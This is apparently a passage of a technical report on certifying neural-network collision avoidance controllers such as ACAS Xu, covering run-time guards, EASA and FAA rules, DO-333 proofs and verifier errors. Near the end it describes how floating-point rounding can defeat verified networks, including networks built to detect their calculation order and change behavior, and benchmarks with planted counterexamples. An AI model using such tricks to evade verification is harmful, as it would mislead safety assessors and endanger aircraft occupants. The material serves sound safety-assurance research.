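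Other traffic is harder to predict than the aircraft's own motion. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), a study of autonomous vehicles, computes reachable sets for short periods during operation. But it assumes that the opposing vehicle keeps its speed and direction, much as many of the ACAS Xu proofs assume an intruder that flies straight. If the intruder turns, neither the monitor's guarantee nor those proofs apply.

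### A guard on fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has been in service on F-16s since 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery maneuver, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up, and takes over when that path would come within a safety margin of the terrain. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

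The system's designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

In 1995, researchers had pilots dive at the ground and pull up at the last moment they found comfortable, to find out when a takeover would feel premature. The designers then measured how much time remained at each pull-up before a recovery would only just clear the ground. They considered a takeover nuisance-free if less than 1.5 seconds remained, because an alert pilot would already have acted. The system therefore has a window of about 1.5 seconds in which to start a recovery that the pilot won't find premature and that will still clear the ground.

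Auto GCAS shows that a monitor and a fixed maneuver can work in service. But it monitors a human pilot, and it protects against hitting the ground, which does not move. A monitor that prevents collisions with other aircraft has to predict what they will do, and one that oversees a neural network may have to intervene far more often.

### The lookup table as fallback

ACAS Xu already has a fallback, because the accepted lookup table has an answer for every state. A Safety Net combines a compressed network with a small extract of the table. To build the extract, engineers compare the network with the full table across the input space before the flight and store the table's answer wherever the two differ. In flight, the software checks the extract for the current state and runs the network only if the state is not there. It does not have to predict the aircraft's motion or wait for a handover.

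Damour, De Grancey and colleagues applied this idea to turn advisories in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). They divided the inputs into boxes between neighboring table values and used network verifiers to find every box where the network might give an advisory that the table does not. Their two chosen network designs agreed with the table in 95.4 and 95.8 percent of cases, and the stored corrections took up less than 0.2 megabytes.

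Published sizes for the networks conflict. Christensen and colleagues report roughly 122 megabytes for those with 50 units per layer, but 45 networks with six such layers need only about 2.4 megabytes at four bytes per weight. Pagetti (2023), one of the paper's authors, gives about 3 megabytes for the networks, which is close to the calculated size, and 4 gigabytes for the table.

The comparison is strict only where the table gives a single advisory throughout a box. In the other 13 percent of boxes, which lie on the borders between advisories, the network may give any advisory found at a corner, even if another corner is closer. The study also covered only one pair of speeds. Including all speeds would increase the number of boxes from 304,000 to about 37 billion. The exact solvers took at least 48 hours for the smaller set, so at the same rate the full set would take more than 600 years.

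In their August 2026 study, Christensen and colleagues avoided the solvers by checking only the grid points. One of their two simplified systems advises turns, and the other advises climbs and descents. Sizes are in mebibytes (MiB), each about 1.05 million bytes.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where network and table disagree | 0.35% | 2.23% |
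| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

An answer takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, and the system needs only one per second.

The memory savings are less impressive than they look. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB needed for ACAS X, but their simplified tables are far smaller. Storing only the best advisory for each grid point, at one byte each, would take about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents, less than the Safety Net uses in either case. The team estimates that a more compact format for the corrections would shrink the climb-and-descent system to about 20 MiB.

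At full scale, each turn network would have to cover about 1.2 billion states instead of 53,792. If it still disagreed with the table at 0.35 percent of those states, storing the corrections alone would take nearly 900 megabytes in the present format. Christensen and colleagues cite a current flight management computer with 512 megabytes of memory. They warn that their sizes are not estimates for a certified system.

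Their guarantee also covers a system that differs from the original design. The original software interpolates the table's scores between grid points, whereas the Safety Net rounds each state to the nearest point. In the turn system, neighboring points can be 9 degrees apart in bearing and 8,000 feet apart in distance, so rounding can change the advisory even when every stored answer is right. A perfect Safety Net would also copy any unsafe advisories in the table, so it can support a claim that the system is no worse than the accepted one, but not a claim that the system never causes a collision.

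### Checking a certificate during operation

When a barrier function, a type of safety certificate, is a neural network, proving that it meets the required conditions in every state can take too long. A vehicle visits only a tiny fraction of those states, so Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu check the conditions only in states the vehicle could soon reach (*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, 2025).

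The monitor observes the state every $\varepsilon$ seconds and uses known limits on the controls to compute all states the system could reach within $h + 2\varepsilon$. Here $h$ is the time the fail-safe needs, such as the time to stop a vehicle, and the extra $2\varepsilon$ covers the time for the check and the wait for the next result. If any of these states violates a condition, the monitor triggers the fail-safe.

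In a simulated satellite docking, an offline verifier could not determine within two hours whether a neural certificate with eight layers of 16 units was valid. The run-time monitor's checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, and the controller issued a new command every 100 milliseconds. For another certificate, which the offline verifier had shown to be faulty, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Looking further ahead finds more faults but also raises alarms about states the satellite may never enter.

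The guarantee requires every check to finish on time, so a low average check time is not enough. Henzinger and colleagues also concede that the fail-safe may react too late if the vehicle is already close to leaving the certified region. Their only test used a linearized model of orbital motion, which is much simpler than the motion of an aircraft in traffic.

### Objections to relying on a guard

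A cautious monitor may take over so often that the network is useless. In the pull-up example with a half-second delay, halving the fallback's acceleration means the monitor must take over at 121 meters above the ground instead of 68. Engineers can let the network keep control for longer by using a stronger fallback, a shorter delay or tighter predictions. These measures work well for terrain, but the set of possible states grows quickly when an intruder may turn in any direction. Engineers can shrink that set only by assuming more about the intruder.

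Some flight phases have no safe fallback. Auto GCAS does not act during landing, aerial refueling or very slow flight. A landing aircraft can often climb away and try again, but only with enough height, speed and fuel. Where no fallback exists, the evidence has to come from the network itself. Hobbs and colleagues stress that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. In collision avoidance, a fallback that could resolve every encounter could also replace the network. The Safety Net is useful only if the network saves enough memory to justify the extra complexity.

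A monitor that uses the same sensors as the network can make the same mistake. If the altitude reading is 20 meters too high, the monitor orders the pull-up 20 meters too low. Engineers can raise the pull-up height by the sensor's known error limit, but this does not protect against an unexpected fault that causes a larger error. A monitor needs another source of position, such as satellite navigation, to detect that a taxiing network has misjudged the centerline. Auto GCAS checks its inputs because a failed navigation unit could cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. When it detects a fault in a supporting system, it does not take over, which prevents a harmful maneuver but leaves the pilot without protection from a ground collision.

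The safety assessment has to cover needless takeovers as well as missed ones, because a needless takeover can also cause an accident. Suppose, using invented figures, that a network heads for danger once in 1,000 flight hours and the guard misses one such case in 100,000. Missed cases then cause one accident in 100 million hours. If the guard also takes over needlessly once in 1,000 hours, and one needless takeover in 10,000 ends in an accident, needless takeovers cause one accident in 10 million hours, ten times as many as missed cases do.

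Guards can also conflict with each other. Avoiding the ground may take a drone into a no-fly zone, and avoiding another aircraft may send it toward a hill. One NASA design deals with the most critical danger first, even if the aircraft then crosses a less important boundary. A single integrated guard can search for a maneuver that avoids both dangers, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

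Supporters of Simplex reply that the switching logic is small enough to verify thoroughly. Verification is still necessary because a small mistake can reverse the logic's effect. For example, two formulas printed in the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues activate the fallback when the system is well inside the safe set and keep the main controller active near the edge. The tutorial's step-by-step algorithms give the correct condition.

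## What European and American authorities require of learned components so far

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has adopted aviation rules specific to neural networks in aircraft, so a learned controller has to meet the same rules as any other equipment. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes those rules as performance-based, meaning that a system must do its intended job without creating an unacceptable hazard, whatever technology it uses. This is difficult to show for a neural network because the usual methods assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the design. According to the roadmap, industry "lacks a method for the safety assurance of AI".

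EASA has published concept papers, which give guidance on learned components, and a first rule proposal, NPA 2025-07. The FAA has a roadmap. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are drafting a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983. None of these documents is binding.

| Document | Kind | State in late 2026 | Learning methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 (March 2024) | guidance | available for early projects | mainly supervised |
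| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | rule proposal | comments closed, responses pending in September | supervised and unsupervised |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | draft guidance | comments closed in August | adds reinforcement learning |
| FAA roadmap (2024) | strategy | first version, with updates planned | networks that stay fixed in flight come first |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | industry standard | draft | supervised |

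In supervised learning, engineers train a network on examples with known right answers. Unsupervised learning looks for patterns in data without such answers. In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions, usually in a simulator, and the training program adjusts it to collect more reward.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has been in force since August 2024, but it applies to aviation through the sector's own rules. The Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, according to a paper by EASA (2026) for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. NPA 2025-07 turns the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation specifications.

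### Assurance of the learning process

Because nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements, EASA asks for **learning assurance**, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in the data and the training. The process must also show that the network reaches its required performance, generalizes to new inputs and is robust to disturbances.

Aircraft software normally follows a V-shaped process. Engineers work down from system requirements to code, then back up through tests of the code, the software and the whole system. EASA adds a second V for the learning, which makes a W:

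1. Engineers write requirements for the learned component and define its operational design domain, the conditions in which it has to work.
2. They collect data that cover this domain and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They train the network and check it against its requirements.
4. They convert it into the version that will run on the aircraft's computer.
5. They test that version on the aircraft's hardware, and then as part of the complete system.

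The middle peak of the W comes at step 3, when engineers have a trained network but no flight software yet. Most of the proofs about ACAS Xu networks concern the network at this stage. Converting it to flight software can change its behavior, for example by rounding its numbers. If two advisories score 1.001 and 1.004 and the aircraft's computer rounds to two decimals, the scores become equal, and the choice depends on how the software breaks ties.

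Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the main objectives in EASA's guidance. The last column here applies them to a network that compresses the ACAS Xu table:

| Objective | What the applicant has to show | For a compressed table |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | The data are complete, accurate and correctly labeled | The table supplies the labels, including any unsafe advisories it contains |
| LM-02, LM-05 | The network meets its performance targets on independent data | It agrees with the table in states left out of training |
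| LM-03 | Training software is qualified if the safety argument relies on it | Engineers can avoid this by checking the finished network |
| LM-04 | There is a numerical limit on errors with new inputs | Engineers can count disagreements at grid points but not between them |
| LM-06 | Conversion for the aircraft does not degrade the network | Rounding does not change advisories in a harmful way |

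Applicants must also make the network's behavior understandable to engineers investigating a fault and to pilots deciding whether to follow its advice. Where a full explanation is impossible, EASA expects extra safety measures. A later change to the aircraft's computer requires a new analysis, because the earlier approval does not carry over automatically.

The objectives state what to show but not how to show it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2026 study of how to specify the operational design domain, notes that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting the objectives. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the methods being explored include run-time monitors and formal analysis of networks. EASA and Collins Aerospace examined formal analysis in a joint project called ForMuLA.

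### Generalization, stability and robustness

A network generalizes if it performs well on inputs that it did not see in training. Objective LM-04 calls for a generalization bound, a limit on the error rate with new inputs. Suppose that a network gets a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ independent test cases wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, which gRoMA also uses, then limits the true error rate $p$ with 95 percent confidence:

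$$p \le \hat{p} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

For a network that makes no mistakes in a million test cases, the generalization bound on its error rate is 0.12 percent, or about 1 in 800. A sharper rule for error-free tests, $3/n$, gives about 1 in 330,000. But a controller that runs once a second produces 3,600 outputs an hour, so even the sharper bound allows a wrong output every 93 hours on average. A major failure is allowed only about once in 100,000 hours. Most single wrong outputs do no harm, but finding out which ones do requires analyzing the closed loop, which a generalization bound does not cover.

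The bound also assumes that the test cases resemble the inputs in service. TaxiNet was much less accurate on dark images than on bright ones, so a bound calculated from mostly bright images would be badly wrong at dusk. The data objectives therefore matter as much as the bound.

Stability means that small input changes, such as sensor noise, cause only small changes in the output. EASA defines robustness more broadly, to include acceptable behavior in adverse or unusual conditions. The local robustness proofs for ACAS Xu are about stability. Since the advisory has to change somewhere as the inputs vary, a workable stability requirement would apply to the scores, or would allow a switch near the border between two advisories as long as both are safe there.

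Robustness is harder to turn into a formal property because engineers have to describe the adverse conditions. They can widen the input ranges of a collision avoidance network, but for a camera they need test images or a model of rain, glare and dirt. EASA funded the MLEAP research project on practical methods for measuring generalization, data coverage and robustness.

### Who decides, and how much depends on it

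EASA classifies AI systems by the role left to humans. A Level 0 system gathers and analyzes information with no link to decisions. A Level 1 system assists a person, and a Level 2 system decides or acts automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, a person has little or no chance to intervene in real time.

The same network can therefore belong to different levels. An ACAS Xu network that advises a remote pilot would presumably be Level 1. If an autopilot followed its advisories while the pilot supervised, it would be Level 2, and without supervision it would be Level 3. The network's weights would be the same at every level, but each step up would remove a chance to catch a mistake. EASA warns that placing a person in the loop is not enough on its own, and expects applicants to provide for training, alerts and a workable way to override the system.

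The ordinary safety assessment still applies, because these levels do not measure how dangerous a failure is. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept learned components only below design assurance levels A and B, and only if they use supervised learning that ends before the flight. Level B normally corresponds to hazardous failures.

This excludes the application that researchers have studied most, a network that chooses collision advisories for ACAS Xu. In its 2023 proposal for airliners, EASA classed wrong and missing collision advisories as hazardous. If it treated ACAS Xu the same way, the network would normally need level B. The network's training would be acceptable, since it learns from the table's scores, but the consequences of its failure would be too serious.

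A fallback controller might get around this limit. The ASTM standard for run-time assurance lets designers relax the demands on a network if other components guard it. But EASA does not reduce a learned component's assurance level merely because it is part of a larger system. An applicant would have to show that the guard is independent and covers the network's failures, and EASA would have to agree that this justifies a lower level from the outset.

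### From guidance to a European rule

EASA's first guidance, which it previewed in 2021, covered only Level 1 systems (Aviation Today, 2021). Issue 02 added Level 2. EASA states in the foreword that the document is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". It can still affect a project before any rule exists, because EASA can refer to it in a Certification Review Item, which records how one applicant will deal with an unusual question.

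NPA 2025-07, published on November 10, 2025, is the first step towards formal rules. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), it includes both supervised and unsupervised learning, so its scope is broader than what EASA first said it would accept.

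The proposal sets out only a general framework. A second proposal will apply that framework to each area of aviation and specify which certification rules change for aircraft makers. EASA planned it for 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. According to EASA, the whole task, known as RMT.0742, covers regulations on crew licensing, air traffic management, drone traffic and aerodromes, along with all related certification specifications.

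The consultation closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on September 10 that EASA's responses to the comments and its second proposal were still pending. The article also described the ten finalists in EASA's competition for AI systems in aviation. The cockpit system among them helps crews organize information and compare options but leaves the decision to the pilot.

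EASA's guidance first covered reinforcement learning in June 2026, in Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. The draft also adds symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge, and Level 3 systems. In some Level 3 operations, the human user may be "remotely present, or not present" (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on August 12. Reinforcement learning is therefore two steps behind supervised learning in Europe, because it appears only in draft guidance and not yet in a rule proposal.

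### The FAA's approach, one project at a time

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general requirements. Under its roadmap, it starts from existing safety processes and replaces them only where they prove inadequate. For new methods, the FAA and an applicant use an issue paper to settle how to show compliance for a particular design. Bezzecchi and colleagues call this a bottom-up strategy, in contrast to EASA's top-down one.

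The roadmap recommends starting with functions whose failure has minor effects, and gaining experience on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. It also distinguishes **learned AI**, which stays fixed after training, from **learning AI**, which keeps changing in service. The first approvals will concern fixed networks, because a network that keeps learning may behave differently after an authority has examined and approved it.

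People remain responsible for systems that use AI. The FAA holds the designer responsible for showing that the system is safe, and it rejects descriptions of AI as a copilot because they blur who is accountable for a failure.

Later documents have added little. The FAA's *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026) classes AI software as an emerging technology and tells applicants to contact the agency because they may need an issue paper. Under both adaptive autopilots and fully autonomous flight controls, it describes the technology as non-deterministic and says policy is still being drafted. But a fixed network without random elements always gives the same output for the same input, so "non-deterministic" does not describe most of the controllers researchers have verified.

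On September 28, 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a June 2026 report on work done between 2021 and 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify learned systems for uses such as flight control and collision avoidance.

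The FAA's case-by-case method lets a company begin without waiting for a complete rulebook, but an agreement about one simple function may provide little guidance for the next, more dangerous one. EASA's method lets companies see the full set of requirements earlier, but no one has yet shown how to meet some of them.

### A joint standard, and a dispute about what to check

European and American authorities both accept DO-178C for ordinary software, so a company that sells aircraft in both markets does not have to prepare two sets of evidence. SAE and EUROCAE have worked on an equivalent standard for machine learning since 2019. They began with a review of existing standards, SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), and are now drafting ED-324/ARP6983.

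The draft's basic unit is the machine learning constituent, which is one or more models plus the data processing they need to run. For ACAS Xu, this would include the 45 networks, the code that scales their five inputs, and probably the code that selects a network. Including the scaling code matters because an error in it can make the output wrong even if the network is perfect. The draft adds a layer between the system-level process of ARP4754B and the software process of DO-178C, and leaves both unchanged.

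*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, sets out the limits of the standard's first issue. The first issue covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic systems, but only supervised learning that stops before deployment. Engineers must first assess the hazards, and they cannot use the standard if the assessment gives a level above C. At level C and below, the number and strictness of the objectives depend on how serious a failure would be.

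According to the presentation, a deployed model is software that is either correct or incorrect. "Correct" here means that the model meets its requirements, which allow some errors. A network that is wrong in 1 percent of cases would count as correct if its requirement allowed 2 percent. Whether a correct network is safe therefore depends largely on whether the safety assessment justifies the permitted error rate.

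The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how engineers develop a model, when the important question is how the finished model behaves. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics that the FAA wants applicants to measure:

- **Precision:** how closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data.
- **Behavior:** what the model does inside its operational design domain, and also outside it.
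- **Expected error:** how large its errors are likely to be in use.
- **Confidence:** how good each output is, as a statistical estimate.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when an input changes slightly.
- **Data completeness:** whether the data cover all valid inputs.

A good argument for examining the finished model is that two training runs with the same data but different random starting weights produce different networks, so a careful process does not determine how the resulting network will behave. Some in industry agree. A panelist quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* argued that engineers should verify a feature by its behavior and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network.

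The argument for process evidence is that realistic testing cannot reveal very rare failures, as Butler and Finelli showed for ordinary software. Checking the finished network therefore cannot replace good data and careful training unless the check covers far more than testing does. Formal proofs can provide that coverage for sensitivity and for behavior within a stated set of inputs, but not for data completeness.

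EASA's main concern was timing, because it wanted the standard ready for its own rulemaking. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of December 31, 2026, and a working group meeting on December 7. EASA therefore had to publish its first rule proposal more than a year before the standard could appear.

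### What the authorities have accepted

The clearest American precedent is a pilot advisory function from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation, so the aim is similar to that of compressing the ACAS Xu table. Collins and the FAA chose the function because a failure would have minor consequences, which corresponds to level D. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

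Collins first submitted descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process, along with test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA then approved an issue paper, applicable to several of its equipment standards, that sets out how this evidence can show compliance. The FAA did not relax its requirements even though the network was only one part of a larger software system.

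Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, conclude that existing processes can certify new machine learning algorithms. The issue paper supports a narrower conclusion, because it is an agreement on the method for one low-risk function, a step short of product approval. The evidence Bezzecchi and colleagues list does not include a formal proof.

EASA's first formal approvals of learned systems were expected by the end of 2025. When EASA summarized its recent AI work for the Asia-Pacific conference in September 2026, it listed concept papers, the rule proposal and research projects, but no approved product. It said industry was exploring AI that assists aircrew.

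The FAA has already accepted ACAS X, a far more critical system. Dynamic programming computes its table from an explicit model of encounters, without training on examples, although the FAA's roadmap describes the system as using risk models "developed through machine learning". Engineers can recalculate any table entry and see what the software will do at that grid point. The acceptance of ACAS X is a precedent for replacing hand-written rules with optimized numbers, but it does not show how to gain approval for a neural network that approximates those numbers.

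### Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

A controller trained by reinforcement learning currently has no settled route to approval in Europe. EASA's initial policy and the first issue of ED-324 both exclude it because of how it learned, even if its weights never change after training. The FAA has not formally excluded such controllers. It distinguishes fixed networks from changing ones, so a controller that learned by trial and error in a simulator and then stayed fixed would count as learned AI, and an applicant could propose an issue paper for it.

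The evidence that the FAA wants would still be hard to produce for reinforcement learning. Measuring precision requires comparing outputs with the expected outputs in the data, but reinforcement learning uses a reward and a simulator instead of a list of right answers. If the reward penalizes late alerts too lightly, the controller may learn to alert late, and checks for mislabeled data will not find the mistake. Engineers would have to validate the reward as a safety requirement and the simulator as a source of data.

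Generalization bounds also become harder to apply, because they assume that test cases come from the same distribution as the inputs in service. A controller's actions affect which states it enters next, so states recorded under an older controller may not represent those a new one will meet. Retraining can change the distribution again. Good average results can also hide dangerous gaps, as they could for the controller from the Johns Hopkins laboratory.

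A developer might try to get around the exclusion by using a reinforcement-learning controller to label millions of states and then training a second network on those labels. The second network would technically be a product of supervised learning, but the data objectives require correct labels, so the developer would have to show that the first controller's actions were right. The ACAS Xu networks partly avoid this difficulty because their labels come from a table that engineers can inspect and compare with an explicit model.

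Network verifiers work on the final weights, so they would work the same way on networks from either training method. This favors the FAA's emphasis on the finished model, although even with a proof, the choice of properties and the plant model would still need to be justified.

The standards committee plans to publish an analysis by June 30, 2027 of what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning. Objectives for controllers trained this way would come only in a later issue of the standard, and the committee has not yet agreed on guidance for levels A and B even for supervised learning. A flight controller that is trained by reinforcement learning and could fail catastrophically would have to wait for both the objectives and the level A and B guidance.

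## What an authority would need before accepting a proof as evidence

Aviation authorities already accept mathematical proofs about ordinary flight software. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to the software standard DO-178C, allows a proof to replace certain tests and sometimes to serve as the main evidence. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes how Airbus has used proofs this way for critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. An engineer writes down what a piece of C code must compute, a programmer writes the code, and a proof tool checks that the code does so for every permitted input. Airbus began before DO-333 existed, so it first had to agree on the method with the authorities, much as an applicant with a neural network does today.

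Cofer and Miller's worked examples in *DO-333 Case Studies* are for a flight guidance system. An applicant with a neural network has to determine what each DO-333 condition means for trained weights.

### The conditions in DO-333

*Relation to safety standards*, a page by the analysis-tool maker AbsInt, quotes a passage under which an analysis counts as formal only if it is sound. Exact solvers and bound propagation meet this condition in theory, but statistical tools such as RoMA do not, because they only estimate how often a property fails.

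Engineers must also know, understand and justify every assumption behind the proof, such as the range of values a sensor can deliver. Many ACAS Xu proofs assume that the intruder flies straight. Engineers know and understand this assumption but can't justify it, because real intruders turn.

A proof about source code must also hold for the executable code that the processor runs. Airbus therefore analyzes what the compiler produces and how the compiler's settings affect it. Military Embedded Systems describes a similar process for SPARK, a programming language designed for proof, and reports discussions of it with the FAA and EASA. An applicant can also prove properties of the executable code directly. The usual objectives for the code then still apply, along with an extra one for checking the verification itself, according to *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code*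 (2020), an informational paper from a user group, the Forum for Aeronautical Software.

DO-333 also replaces the usual measurement of test coverage, in part with a check that the requirements are complete, meaning that they specify an output for every input condition. The ten ACAS Xu properties fail this check because they leave most encounters without a required advisory. The lookup table gives an advisory at every grid point, so requiring agreement with the table comes closer to satisfying DO-333 than requiring the ten properties does.

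Other checks are meant to find unintended links between inputs and outputs, and code that serves no requirement. They reveal little about a neural network, because nearly every output depends on every input and no weight has a requirement of its own. One alternative is the Overarching Properties, a set of criteria that the FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies to a learned function at the highest assurance level. Under these criteria, an applicant shows that the intended behavior is right, that the system delivers it, and that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm.

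### When a tool needs its own approval

Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification, its own approval process, if engineers rely on its output without checking it separately. DO-330, which *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) outlines, sets out how to qualify a tool at five levels of strictness. A code generator can put an error into flight software, so it needs the strictest level for level A software. A verifier can only fail to detect an error, so it needs one of the two least strict levels, even for level A software. At the least strict level, a company mainly has to show that the tool does what the company needs it to do. The next level also requires evidence about how the tool was developed.

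Qualification covers one version of a tool with stated settings. Network verifiers are research software, and in the VNN-COMP competition each team supplies the settings for its own tool. A company would have to freeze a version, write requirements for it and test it against them. The company could avoid most of this work by having a separate program check every result.

### Wrong verdicts

Network verifiers make mistakes. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks and planted 206 counterexamples in them, hidden from the quick searches that tools run before attempting a proof. Any tool that reported "proved" for a problem with a planted counterexample was wrong. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, all made this error.

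The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a software library that both tools use. For layers that average small patches of an image, the library assumed that each patch starts where the previous one ends. When patches overlapped, it computed wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the fault, but it shows that agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they share code. Marabou's errors are still unexplained, though its developers suspect the connection to an outside optimizer.

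None of these false proofs involved plain layered ReLU networks, the type used for ACAS Xu. But only 31 of the planted counterexamples were in networks of this type, so the test could easily have missed a rare fault.

Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition had at least one incorrect result in the main track. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. These totals include missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. nnenum's errors matter here because it produced the faster proofs of the ten ACAS Xu encounters and does the network checks inside N³V. But 54 of its 58 errors came from a set of text classifiers.

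The three tools that solved every ACAS Xu problem did better. PyRAT and Vibecheck had no incorrect results, and α,β-CROWN had one, on a new edition of SoundnessBench. Results can change a lot from year to year. SobolBox had 437 incorrect results in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, and two in 2026.

The competition's organizers can miss false proofs because they usually don't know the right answer in advance. They reject a proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

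Tools can also interpret the same property differently, and for certification a misread property would be as harmful as a false proof. The competition's original language for writing properties had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own software to read it, and the tools differed subtly. A version released in 2026 has a formal grammar and strict types.

### Certificates that a small program can check

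A verifier can write out its reasoning as a certificate for a separate program to check. Take the earlier network $y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, with $x$ between −1 and 1, and the property that $y$ is at most 1. The verifier splits the problem at $x = 0$. If $x$ is at least 0, a counterexample would have to satisfy

$$y - x \le 0, \qquad x \le 1, \qquad -y < -1$$

Adding the three inequalities gives $0 < 0$, which is impossible. If $x$ is at most 0, the inequalities are

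$$y + x \le 0, \qquad -x \le 1, \qquad -y < -1$$

and they also add up to $0 < 0$. The certificate lists the split and a multiplier for each inequality, which here is always 1. The checker multiplies, adds and confirms that the cases cover every input. It doesn't need to know how the verifier chose the split or found the multipliers.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) stores the multipliers as fractions, so the checker can use exact arithmetic and nobody has to trust the verifier. Relying on a checker works only if it is much simpler than the verifier and gives strong guarantees, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) says Marabou's built-in checker falls short because it uses floating-point arithmetic. Researchers have since built a formally verified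 checker.

Few verifiers can produce proof certificates so far, and most of those use their own format. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that writes its proofs in a standard format for an independent checker. Its proofs were valid in the vast majority of cases. An applicant would need a valid proof for every case it relies on, but a rejected proof at least shows where evidence is missing.

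Certificates also require time and memory. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that they can be very large and that verifiers have to switch off some of their shortcuts to produce them. The PICID team removed unnecessary steps from proofs, which made them 37 to 82 percent smaller but slowed verification by 7 to 20 percent (*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, 2025). The organizers of VNN-COMP describe mandatory certificates as a long-term goal.

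The same question of trust arises when engineers use a result about a network in a larger proof. In the antibiotic study by Sirman and colleagues, a proof assistant checks the argument about the whole system but takes the network property as an axiom, so it would not detect an error in Marabou's result.

### Rounding errors

Even a perfect certificate usually describes a network that calculates with exact numbers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that rounding errors can make image classifiers misclassify pictures for which a verifier has ruled out any error. They changed the brightness of a picture until the verifier, MIPVerify, could only just prove that no small change would alter the classification. They then found the permitted change that came closest to altering it, and added tiny random variations, up to 0.0000002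 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, until rounding errors changed the classification.

The order of operations also matters. In single precision (32-bit) arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. If the computer subtracts first, the answer is 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that use such effects to detect the order or precision of the calculations and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested gave a wrong guarantee for these networks. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, but the result shows that a proof about the exact network does not guarantee how the running software will behave.

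Many verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations but not on the computer that will run the network. Their bounds are correct for the network's output computed without rounding. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules so that a counterexample can refute a proof only if it works with no tolerance in one fixed software setup. But a counterexample that misses the output condition by up to 0.0001 still earns full points, so two tools can both score for opposite answers to the same problem.

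For a collision avoidance network, engineers could prove a safety margin. Suppose that rounding changes each score by at most $\varepsilon$. If the best advisory beats every other by more than $2\varepsilon$ in exact arithmetic, it also wins on the aircraft. For a sum of $n$ products, a standard bound on the error is

$$|\text{computed} - \text{exact}| \le \frac{nu}{1 - nu}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i x_i|$$

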